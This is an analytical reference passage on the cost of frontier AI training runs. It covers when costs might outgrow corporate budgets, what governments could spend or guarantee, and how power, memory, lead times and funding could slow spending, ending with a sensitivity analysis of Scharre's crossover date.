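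But much of that equipment serves customers, so it is fairer to compare what each side could spend on computing for research and training. A large company could spend between $30 billion and $90 billion in 2026. A US government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or NASA's peak could spend $122 billion to $244 billion a year. In the United States, there is therefore still a range of spending that only the government could reach, but it now begins at about $100 billion a year rather than $20 billion.

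The range is also narrow given how fast costs have grown. Scharre's extreme of $1 trillion is ten times $100 billion, and if spending grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, it would cover that increase in less than three years. A government that took over because companies had run out of money would soon face the same problem.

Other governments have less money to spend than the United States. The Chinese and EU economies each produce around $20 trillion a year, and 0.4% of that is $80 billion, which an American company might be able to match. To outspend the richest companies, either would have to spend a larger share of its income than the United States did on the atomic bomb.

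### What governments spend now

Current public programmes are far smaller than these historical yardsticks. The Trump administration has compared its Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI in scientific research, to the Manhattan Project. In October 2026, the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic и AMD вложат более $1 млрд в научную программу Трампа* that OpenAI, Anthropic and AMD would put more than $1 billion into the programme, while the federal government was due to add $100 million. The federal contribution is less than a thousandth of $122 billion. The administration wants the owners of chips and data centres to pay most of the cost while it cuts public research budgets.

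A platform called National Compute will give researchers access to the programme's computing resources. It is meant to combine 2 gigawatts of capacity by 2030, about twice the power of Colossus 2, and has 750 megawatts reserved so far. But this capacity will come from many providers and serve many users, so it is not designed for a single enormous training run. Genesis is only part of federal spending on AI, since agencies also buy AI services through ordinary contracts.

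The European Union's InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion in public and private investment. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it will support four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each. They put the capital cost of a 100,000-processor cluster at $3 billion to $5 billion, so five would cost $15 billion to $25 billion. All five would have slightly fewer processors than Colossus 2, which has about 550,000.

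Gulf states have made larger commitments. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates has invested about $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024. That is around $60 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of the country's GDP, so a state with large investment funds can spend a far larger share of its GDP than in the American examples. But buying stakes in foreign AI companies is very different from training a model. The Emirates still depends on American chips and has accepted limits on its cooperation with China to get them.

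Saudi Arabia plans to invest more than $100 billion through its state-backed company HUMAIN, which is aiming for 2.2 gigawatts of data centres. At the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI gives as typical, those would cost about $84 billion. Like Saudi Arabia's, most national programmes depend on foreign companies. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which about 70% of projects involve at least one foreign partner, usually an American one.

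Woodward and Rogoyski compare only countries that depend on American or Chinese models, so they give no figure for China's own spending. That figure would matter most, because China is the only country besides the United States that produces leading models. The two countries control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier AI.

Companies now own most of the largest AI supercomputers. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) found that the private sector's share of their computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Tooze considers the Manhattan Project a poor comparison for AI because the wartime government directed and paid for it, whereas technology companies first funded AI from their own cash and now rely increasingly on Wall Street. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also argues that nuclear analogies are leading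 AI policy astray.

### How a government could pay

*Who Could Fund Future Artificial Intelligence Development?* (Parker, Miller and Levaunt, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, sets out possible futures according to who pays for training. It describes a disagreement over whether governments must coordinate the investment or private companies could manage it themselves. Corporate spending since then supports the view that companies could manage, at least at today's costs. If costs outgrow company budgets, a government could run a project itself, share one with companies and allies, or make it cheaper for companies to raise money.

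#### A national project

In the national project that Berg and Ho describe, the US government takes the initiative, pools the private sector's AI computing power and invests a share of GDP similar to that spent at the peak of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China made such a project its top recommendation. Berg and Ho calculate how much computing power it could buy, but do not recommend or predict one.

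The estimate assumes that the government invests $244 billion a year for three years and spends 80% of it on hardware, and that the computing speed a dollar buys grows by 30% a year. In mid-2025, a dollar bought 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. At full speed, the chips from all three years would together perform about 1.7 × 10²² operations a second. Lower-precision arithmetic would double that speed, and the training run would achieve 40% of the doubled speed in practice. Over 100 days, this comes to 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, nearly 6,000 times as many as were used to train GPT-4.

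Another calculation, based on Nvidia's projected sales in the United States, gives 27 million H100-equivalents and about 3 × 10²⁹ operations. Berg and Ho settle on 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2027, roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They think this would be feasible because companies already planned to open 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired power plants in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders first.

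The project would spend $732 billion in total, but its largest run would cost much less by Scharre's measure. The hardware would cost about $586 billion, and spreading that over four years of use gives about $40 billion for a 100-day run. This is this reference's own calculation, but it is consistent with Scharre's constant-growth projection, in which a slightly larger run costs $50 billion in 2030. A company with an annual research and training budget of $50 billion could afford a run of perhaps $5 billion to $12.5 billion. Even a project on the scale of NASA at its peak would pay for a run only three to eight times as expensive as the company's.

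The main argument for a national project is that it could concentrate resources now divided between competitors. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling existing computing power, without any extra electricity, would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. This argument has become stronger as private spending has grown. The four largest companies plan to invest about $730 billion in 2026, so the government would need control of their machines more than it would need new ones.

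Taking control of these machines would also reduce the cloud revenue that helps pay for the next generation of chips. Berg and Ho point out that a government might start such a project during a war over Taiwan, where many of the world's advanced chips are made, and Nvidia might then be unable to deliver. Very large orders could raise chip prices, and experiments and derisking runs would still take time however much the government spent. The US government has started nothing on this scale, so Berg and Ho's date of 2027 is no longer realistic.

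A government may be able to control frontier AI without paying for it. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign from domestic users, so it turned the models off for everyone. International access to the more widely used model returned on 1 July. The administrative order cost taxpayers almost nothing and, within days, gave the government control over who could use the models.

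#### A partnership with allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. It would begin with a pilot project and expand gradually if the pilot worked. Later, the remaining frontier projects would join, and the partners would seek agreements with their adversaries. All the largest training runs would take place at a few heavily protected sites.

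Belfield argues that such a partnership would be more legitimate, more secure and less likely to provoke rivals than a project led by technology companies or a single state. He expects countries and companies to join because membership would give them access to advanced chips. Allies could also share the cost. If the European Union matched the American contribution of 0.4% of GDP, the annual budget would rise from $122 billion to about $200 billion.

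Allies would have to trust the United States not to cut them off, though, and the Anthropic order has made that harder. Its first version did not exempt allied countries, and the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Companies would also have to give up independent projects that some can still afford. Belfield accepts that such institutions may take years or decades to build. He adds that the case for them would be much weaker if larger training runs stopped producing better models, or if better algorithms made such runs unnecessary.

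#### Loan guarantees

With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if a company cannot. Lenders then take less risk and accept a lower interest rate, so the company can borrow more. The government pays little at first but could owe a very large amount if the company fails.

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal* on 5 November 2025 that a federal "backstop" could attract investment in AI infrastructure, where lenders do not know how long data centres will keep their value. According to AFP's *After criticism, OpenAI retracts government guarantee idea* (2025), OpenAI's planned expansion would cost more than $1 trillion.

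Friar soon withdrew the suggestion, saying she had meant that government and the private sector should both play their part in building industrial capacity (Wheeler, *OpenAI Floats Federal Support for AI Infrastructure*, 2025). The next day, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres (Bloomberg Law, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). A day later, unnamed officials ruled out a backstop (Bloomberg Law, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

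Critics objected that taxpayers would cover the losses from speculative investments while shareholders kept the profits. One critic in Common Dreams' *Warning Against Taxpayer Bailout for Big Tech, Critics Fume* accused the industry of asking the government to prop up a bubble before it burst. Supporters can reply that a guarantee costs nothing if the borrower repays, and that the government might get much more computing capacity built than it would by spending the same money directly.

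Market prices show roughly what a government guarantee is worth. According to Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, the cloud company CoreWeave has about $50 billion of debt. In November 2026, insuring that debt against default cost 13.14% a year. At that price, insuring all of it would cost about $6.6 billion a year, which is roughly the subsidy CoreWeave would receive from a free guarantee. Alphabet or Microsoft would gain far less, because they can already borrow cheaply. Guarantees would therefore help weaker companies most and do less to raise the limit for the strongest ones.

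A rescue has opponents on both left and right. Horowitz, a conservative columnist, compares the situation to the bank bailouts of 2008 and 2009. Leading House Democrats have drafted a resolution against giving public money or special regulatory help to companies that fail because of AI investments, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. Democrats will have a majority in the Congress that begins in January 2027, so an explicit guarantee has become less likely.

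Less visible support may be easier to pass. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (2026), Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer call a permitting bill that the Senate approved in November a covert bailout. The bill promises AI companies no money, but would make it easier for them to build data centres and obtain power. "Bailout" is a strong word for a bill that would also help financially healthy companies, but the bill would let developers build more with the same money, without large public spending.

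#### Shares and public ownership

Governments can also buy shares. In 2025, the US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, without taking a board seat. Deutscher (2026) reported in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* that, by June 2026, the administration was considering similar stakes in AI developers. When *TIME* later asked Trump about investing in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

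CoinGape, a cryptocurrency news site, also cites reports that OpenAI had discussed offering the government a 5% stake. At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking, that stake would be worth $70 billion. If the government bought newly issued shares at that price, OpenAI could pay for more than a year of computing at its 2026 rate. If OpenAI instead gave the government the shares so that the public could benefit from its growth, it would raise no money for training.

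Shares would give taxpayers part of the profits, which a loan guarantee would not. But a government that owns part of a company has a financial reason to regulate it gently and protect it from competitors.

Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes calls for public control of computing capacity and electricity, modelled on the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA). Henry Ford bid for government factories and a dam on the Tennessee River in 1921, but Congress rejected his offer and later created the TVA to run public power projects. Public computing could give researchers and smaller companies access to computing capacity without letting a few suppliers set the prices. But to train frontier models, the government would still have to buy the chips and replace them as they aged.

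The United States is more likely to support private developers than to replace them. It has put little federal money into Genesis, expects companies to pay for most of it, and has shown with Anthropic that it can control access to a model without owning it. A military crisis could change this quickly, as the Second World War did for nuclear physics. Without one, a government would probably have little reason to fund training itself until companies reached their spending limits.

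### Who would be left out

Scharre names the United States, China and the European Union as examples of the few actors that might still afford the most capable models. The European Union has the money but no developer at the frontier. The 50 top-ranked models in the CNAS index all come from the United States or China. European developers would also have to import their chips and pay about twice as much for industrial electricity as American developers.

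China's difficulty is access to chips. Scharre calculates the cost for a country whose chips stay at the 2020 level because of export controls. A frontier model that cost others $1.5 billion in 2026 would cost this country more than $10 billion. A model that cost others $10 billion in 2028 would cost it $120 billion, well above 0.4% of China's GDP. He treats these figures as an upper bound because China can make better chips of its own, but the extra cost would grow every year as long as the controls worked.

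Countries and companies that cannot afford the frontier could still train equally capable models a few years later. Scharre's halving time of 8.4 months for algorithms combines with his 25.2 months for chips, so the cost of matching an older model falls faster than either would suggest:

1/8.4 + 1/25.2 = 1/6.3

The cost of matching a given model therefore halves every 6.3 months and falls by a factor of about 52 in three years. Scharre projects that matching a $10 billion model from 2028 would cost $160 million in 2031 and $10 million in 2033. His projections start from about $8.6 billion, which he rounded up to $10 billion. An exact $10 billion would fall to $190 million by 2031.

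More recent estimates vary widely. Woodward and Rogoyski put the halving time for algorithms at about eight months. Combined with Epoch AI's newer figure of 1.7 years for chips, that would bring the cost down to $130 million by 2031. But their estimate for algorithms is not an independent check, because it comes from a 2024 study by Epoch AI researchers, whose work Scharre also relies on.

Woodward and Rogoyski also give an example that implies a much slower decline. They say a 2023 model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train would cost less than $10 million to reproduce in 2026. If the cost fell from $50 million to $5 million, it halved only every 10.8 months, and matching the $10 billion model would still cost about $1 billion in 2031. A large technology company could easily pay that, but most universities and many governments could not.

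| Basis | Cost halves every | Cost in 2031 of matching a $10 billion model of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight months for algorithms, 1.7 years for chips | 5.7 months | $130 million |
| Scharre's rates | 6.3 months | $190 million |
| Replication example, $50 million to $5 million in three years | 10.8 months | $1 billion |

Many users will not need to train a model, because some developers publish their models' parameters, or weights, for anyone to download. Scharre found that open equivalents appeared 35 months after DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, 14 months after GPT-3 and seven months after GPT-3.5. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that it would cost a country tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars to run open models for its government and essential services.

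Open models are still behind on some important tasks. In July 2026, British and American government institutes tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. It achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in none of 41 tests, while the best closed models averaged 20. These results measure a gap in ability, not how many months Kimi K3 is behind. The institutes had turned off the American models' safeguards for the tests.

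A government that paid for a frontier model would have strong security reasons to keep the model's weights and training methods secret. Outsiders would then have to discover the better algorithms themselves. If they benefited only from better chips, matching a model that cost $10 billion in 2028 would still cost them about $3.7 billion in 2031.

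## What could slow spending before it reaches the corporate limit?

Scharre's late date requires spending growth to slow while a training run still costs far less than companies could spend, so something other than the corporate limit would have to slow it. New data centres and chip factories might take longer to build, power or memory might run short, investors might stop paying, or developers might choose to train less.

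These causes can delay the crossover or bring it forward. If lenders refuse to finance a larger cluster, less money goes into training and the crossover comes later. If memory chips become scarce, the same training run costs more, and a developer who still wants it reaches the limit sooner.

### Lead times

The lead time of an AI project is the time between planning a model and deploying it. It grows with the size of the project, because a developer can rent a few thousand chips within days but may have to wait years for a new chip factory. Epoch AI gives these estimates:

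| Investment in computing | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About six months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | One to two years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | Two to three years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | Two years |
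| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | Four to five years |

On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, although the same article also gives a figure of eight months.

Long lead times could slow spending because investors do not know what a much larger model will earn. Epoch AI expects them to pay for a tenfold increase, wait until customers are using the resulting models, and then decide whether to continue, because paying for a thousandfold increase all at once would be ruinous if it were a mistake. Each round has a longer lead time than the one before, so investors wait longer for evidence.

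Epoch AI applies this to OpenAI, which had more than $15 billion worth of computing in 2025 and was expanding it about 2.2 times a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI estimates that longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

If each tenfold increase added only one year to the schedule, the total delay would be less than two years, so the waits must accumulate to reach 2035. A simple reconstruction made for this reference shows how they could. At 2.2 times a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. Suppose the lead time at the start of each increase is added to that, about two years at $15 billion and three years at $150 billion. OpenAI's computing would then be worth $150 billion in 2030 and $1 trillion in 2035.

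In this reconstruction, the doubling time is about 18 months until 2030 and 21 months afterward. Scharre's taper gives 17 months in 2027 and 22 months in 2030. Lead times could therefore produce a slowdown about as strong as the one he assumed. But even if a developer's total computing grew more slowly, Epoch AI thinks the computation used for training could keep growing fivefold a year for another year or two, because the developer could use a larger share of its computing for training.

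Spending has not followed this pattern so far. Epoch AI based its growth rate on OpenAI's spending on computing, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. Another year at the same rate would have brought it to $29 billion, but OpenAI's budget for 2026 is about $50 billion. Developers have also built some sites unusually fast. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days, while a typical data centre of that size takes one to two years.

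Companies have been placing new orders before seeing the results of earlier ones. In August 2026, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, 2026) put Google's share of these advance commitments at $811 billion. By the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments, according to 聯合新聞網. Ordering years ahead lets a company keep growing despite long lead times, but it learns whether the investment pays off only after it has committed the money. Spending is therefore less likely to slow gradually and more likely to slow sharply later.

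Late deliveries sometimes hold spending back. They reduced Microsoft's investment between July and September 2026 from a planned $50 billion to $45.2 billion. 聯合新聞網 reports that Microsoft expects some of the delayed capacity in the first half of 2027, so the delay postpones the spending by a few months.

### Power, chips, data and latency

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether the computation used for the largest training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. That would lead to a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's. For each physical constraint, the study estimated the largest run that would be possible by then:

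| Constraint | Available by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion words and word fragments, or the equivalent in images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
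| Latency | Runs of up to nine months | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits how fast a model can be trained. A model learns from its data in batches, and the chips must finish one batch before they start the next. Adding chips shortens the time per batch only up to a point, so a very large model could take too long to train no matter how much money the developer had.

The study concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. The most likely obstacle was power, followed by chip production. The study did not settle whether anyone would pay for the cluster, which it estimated would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

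That run would be nearly eight times larger than the one Scharre's tapered projection gives for 2030, and slightly smaller than the one in his constant-growth projection. If the study is right, physical limits would allow almost the full growth rate until the end of the decade, and something else would have to cause the taper. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly describes chip shortages as significant but unlikely to stop the largest runs from growing at current rates before 2030, provided that investment continues.

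#### Power and the largest sites

Epoch AI estimated the power a training run would need in 2030 by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 Meta model whose training cluster had a capacity of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But its chips would be four times as energy-efficient, simpler number formats would double that efficiency, and the run would last three times as long. Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, so it would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts.

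Pilz and colleagues took a different approach in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, extending the growth of the largest systems since 2019. The hardware cost of these systems had risen by a factor of 1.9 a year and their power needs had doubled every year. If that continued, the leading system would develop as follows:

| June of | AI chips | Power | Hardware cost (2025 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 300,000 | 0.6 gigawatts | $14 billion |
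| 2027 | 500,000 | 1 gigawatt | $25 billion |
| 2028 | 800,000 | 2 gigawatts | $50 billion |
| 2029 | 1.3 million | 5 gigawatts | $100 billion |
| 2030 | 2 million | 9 gigawatts | $200 billion |

The building and its power supply would add about $10 billion per gigawatt, bringing the cost of the 2030 system to $290 billion. Three months of training on it would cost around $16 billion if yearly costs were the same share of the purchase price as in Epoch AI's model of a typical data centre.

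Pilz and colleagues think companies could obtain the chips and the money, but that power will probably be the main constraint. Nine gigawatts is the output of about nine nuclear reactors, and no existing industrial site uses that much. Developers could spread a run across several sites, as Google reportedly did for Gemini. A local power shortage would then limit the size of a site, but not necessarily the developer's spending.

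By the autumn of 2026, the largest site, Colossus 2, was already about as large as the system that Pilz and colleagues projected for June 2027. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* relays a *Financial Times* report that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 7 gigawatts. The plan suggests that SpaceX does not intend to slow down, but it is far from certain that the company could obtain the equipment and electricity so quickly.

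Grid connections remain slow. Epoch AI's 2024 study found that new American power plants waited about five years to connect to the grid, and that transmission lines typically took ten years to complete. Local opposition has since become another obstacle. In the second quarter of 2026, at least 45 data centre projects worth $68 billion stalled or fell behind schedule, according to Data Center Watch figures reported in the Vietnamese article *Cơn khát AI khiến giá RAM tăng phi mã*. The article also cites a survey in which 65% of respondents opposed an AI data centre near their home and 11% supported one. The stalled or delayed projects are worth less than a tenth of what Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026, though a project's value normally covers several years of spending.

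#### Memory

Shortages of chip components have worsened since 2024. Epoch AI expected high-bandwidth memory (fast memory that sits next to the processor) and advanced packaging (which joins the two) to limit chip production. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, cites evidence that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025. They used only about 12% of the production of advanced processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. Chip designers can still take processor capacity from makers of phones and computers, but more memory and packaging will mostly have to come from new factories.

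Those factories will take years. SK Hynix, one of the three large memory makers, expects demand to exceed its capacity until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*. One of its new plants, a $13 billion project, won't open until then. The head of Micron, another of the three, expects supply to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*.

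Manufacturers can meanwhile make more high-bandwidth memory by producing less of other kinds. Engadget cites a Samsung executive who expects high-bandwidth memory to rise from 20% of all DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, in 2026 to nearly 30% in 2027. If total DRAM output grew by 4%, production of high-bandwidth memory would rise by more than half, which is within the 30% to 100% annual growth that Epoch AI assumed for AI chips. But some expect the share to reach about 40% by 2029. With the same growth in total output, production of high-bandwidth memory would grow by about 20% a year after 2027, below that range, so the shortage could limit the number of chips unless new factories opened sooner.

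### When scarcity raises the price

The memory shortage has not reduced spending. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* reports that worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments rose only about 4%. Buyers therefore paid around four and a half times as much per unit. Microsoft expects higher memory and storage costs to add to its capital expenditure in the first half of 2027.

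The effect of higher memory prices on the crossover depends on how developers respond. Suppose memory makes up a tenth of the price of a $30 billion cluster and then becomes four times as expensive. The same cluster now costs $39 billion. If the developer keeps to its $30 billion budget, it gets about 23% less computing power, and the crossover date does not change. If it pays the extra 30%, its spending moves closer to the limit, but it does not get a better model.

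While costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, a lasting 30% price rise brings the crossover forward by about four months. Under Scharre's taper, by the mid-2030s costs take more than two years to double, and the same price rise brings the crossover forward by nearly a year. The effect disappears if prices fall back before the crossover.

Power shortages can have the same effect. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that building and fueling its own gas-fired power plants would cost a developer about 20% as much as its chips, rising to 40% by 2030. A developer that generates its own power instead of waiting for a grid connection gets its cluster sooner but pays more for it.

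Rising prices also make the investment figures harder to interpret, because some of the growth in capital expenditure since 2025 has paid for more expensive components rather than more computing power. Epoch AI's measurements of chip performance per dollar end in 2025, before most of the increase in memory prices, so performance per dollar may now be improving more slowly than Epoch's trend.

Prices could fall again if demand weakens just as the new factories open. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises the possibility of overcapacity after the current shortage. Training would then become cheaper, and the crossover would come later.

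### Could funding run short around 2029?

Vladimir Nesov forecasts that funding will run short around 2029 without a transformative commercial success. He considers the full price of a training system, including buildings. Systems with 100,000 H100 chips cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and he puts OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, at $22 billion to $28 billion in 2026, which implies growth of about 2.35 times a year. At that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers just about plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which he does not.

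If spending then stopped growing, computation would grow only as fast as chips improved, about 1.4-fold a year instead of 3.55-fold. Training systems would become about 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until around 2050. Nesov also expects developers to run out of natural text before the end of the decade. They could repeat their data or train on video, but if larger runs brought smaller improvements, investors would have less reason to pay for them.

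He bases his estimate of what companies could afford on today's largest technology firms, which each earn on the order of $100 billion a year from products useful to almost everyone. If AI remains only moderately better than it is now, he thinks a winning AI company might earn a similar amount. That could support a $200 billion site every two years, but not a trillion-dollar one. AI that could do a substantial part of human work would compete for tens of trillions of dollars in wages, so the limit would be far higher.

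One commenter argued that chips could become cheaper because Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink once demand stopped growing so fast. Nesov replied that this would let developers buy more computing without changing how much money they had. He estimated that removing the avoidable margins altogether would save less than three of the 22 years.

Another commenter looked at chip production instead of budgets and expected available computing to keep growing by a factor of about 1.56 a year. Nesov accepted this as roughly plausible if investment also grew by 10% a year, which would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. A third objection was that the slowdown could be stronger, because chipmakers whose sales stopped growing would have less money for research, and chips might improve more slowly too. Others thought actual AI revenue would be a better guide than guesses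 about the eventual market.

The evidence since then fits the first half of Nesov's argument. Colossus 2 is estimated to cost $30 billion to $36 billion, slightly above his figure for 2026. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, equivalent to $46 billion a year, is already nearly half the amount he used as a guide. The second half depends on what AI earns by 2028, and Nesov says only that he cannot rule out the long slowdown.

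OpenAI's own plans also pointed to slower growth. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used a press report of the company's spending projections to 2030 and found that its computing would keep growing at about the 2018 to 2025 rate until around 2028, and more slowly afterwards.

Whitfill and colleagues also estimated how this would affect AI progress. In their model, if computing for research and training grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Under OpenAI's projection, AI that succeeds half the time at tasks taking a person a month would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Slower progress could make investors less willing to pay, which would prolong the slowdown. The model assumes that AI cannot speed up its own development without more computing, and its experimental support comes from only two families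 of AI models.

In Bank of America's November 2026 survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one large data centre operator to announce lower capital expenditure within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff*. Only 16% wanted companies to invest more. But among customers, none of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies planned to reduce their AI budget. Oracle, unlike the other operators, has said when it expects its capital expenditure to fall: in its 2029 financial year, after a peak in 2027 and 2028. By then it wants to fund its growth without outside money.

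A funding limit on clusters could end the rapid growth of training costs well before a single run reaches $20 billion. Three months on Nesov's $140 billion system would cost about $8 billion. If spending then grew by 10% a year, a rate he considered plausible, a run would pass $20 billion only around 2038. That date is within Scharre's range, but costs would follow a very different path, growing fast until 2028 and much more slowly afterwards.

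### Pauses in training

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026 because of safety concerns. A short pause saves little money, because the developer has already bought or leased the machines and can use many of them for other work. Anthropic's computing costs still rose in the third quarter. OpenAI publishes no comparable quarterly figures, so any effect on its budget is unknown. A pause of a year or more could save more, since a developer with no new models to sell might lose revenue and cancel future orders.

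Late deliveries caused Microsoft's recent $5 billion cut to its spending plan. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) notes that Meta raised the lower end of its own plan by the same amount.

### A taper, a sudden stop or no slowing yet

Total spending on AI infrastructure has not begun to slow. Fitzgerald puts the four operators' capital expenditure at more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier and 22% from the previous quarter. Higher memory prices account for part of the increase, but the largest sites have also added power capacity and chips quickly. The evidence is still too weak to tell whether spending on single training runs has begun to slow.

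Lead times are the best reason to expect spending to slow gradually, because they grow with scale and could lengthen the doubling time by about as much as Scharre assumed. But companies have so far avoided much of the delay by ordering years in advance, and those orders will keep spending high for some time even if revenue disappoints. OpenAI's projections, Oracle's plans and Nesov's calculation suggest that a slowdown is more likely from about 2028. It could be abrupt if investors lose confidence while the companies still owe money for earlier orders.

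The timing of such a slowdown matters more than its cause. On Scharre's constant-growth curve, a training run passes $20 billion around the start of 2029. A funding shortage in 2028 could delay the crossover by a decade. If funding ran short in 2029 instead, a run would already have passed Scharre's limit.

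## How far does the date move when the assumptions change?

Scharre's crossover date depends on the starting cost, how fast costs grow, how that growth tapers and the limit on corporate spending. With a limit of $20 billion, his inputs give a crossover around the start of 2029 if growth stays constant, and in the second half of 2034 if it tapers. The dates below are this reference's own calculations unless otherwise credited. Each calculation changes only one input unless stated otherwise.

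Let n be the number of times the cost must double to reach the limit. From $50 million to $20 billion, n is 8.64. Let D be the doubling time at the start, in months, and k the number of months that the taper adds to it each year. The wait in years, t, is then:

constant growth: t = n × D/12

tapered growth: t = (D/k) × (e^(kn/12) − 1)

The second line is the tapered cost formula solved for time. Under constant growth, each doubling of cost adds D/12 years, or about ten months. Under the taper, a doubling takes 29 months by the second half of 2034, so a factor-of-two error moves the date about three times as far as it would under constant growth.

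### Growth rate and taper

In an appendix, Scharre names three sources of uncertainty: what current models cost, how fast costs have grown, and how closely future growth will follow past growth. For past growth, he gives a 95% interval of 7.3 to 13.5 months for the doubling time, which means costs grow by a factor of 1.9 to 3.1 a year. In 2030, one training run would cost $7 billion at the slow end of that range and $450 billion at the fast end.

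The dates are much closer together. In his table, the cost reaches $20 billion in 2027 at the fast end of the interval and in 2032 at the slow end. He concludes that the uncertainty moves such milestones by "only around one to three years in either direction".

He worked this out only for constant growth. With his taper of 1.5 months a year, every wait becomes 1.8 times as long, regardless of the initial doubling time. The same interval then lasts eight years instead of four and a half, from 2031 to 2039.

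The next table varies the doubling time and the taper together. It gives the calendar year in which the cost passes $20 billion, counting from the start of 2022. (Scharre rounds to the nearest year, so he has 2032 where the table has 2031.)

| Months added to the doubling time each year | Starts at 7.3 months | Starts at 9.7 months | Starts at 13.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2027 | 2029 | 2031 |
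| 0.5 | 2028 | 2030 | 2033 |
| 1.0 | 2029 | 2032 | 2036 |
| 1.5 (main projection) | 2031 | 2034 | 2039 |
| 2.0 | 2033 | 2037 | 2043 |
| 3.0 | 2040 | 2046 | 2056 |

The larger the taper, the more each further increase delays the crossover. In the middle column, raising the taper from zero to one month delays the crossover by about three years, and raising it from two months to three delays it by nine. A forecaster who expects a strong slowdown therefore needs to know its strength quite precisely to name a date, and nobody has measured that strength.

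### Starting cost and limit

Scharre estimates that the final training run of GPT-4 cost $50 million, with a 90% interval of $30 million to $90 million. He considers an error of up to a factor of two unimportant. That is fair for costs, since the growth rate alone can change the 2030 cost by a factor of more than 60.

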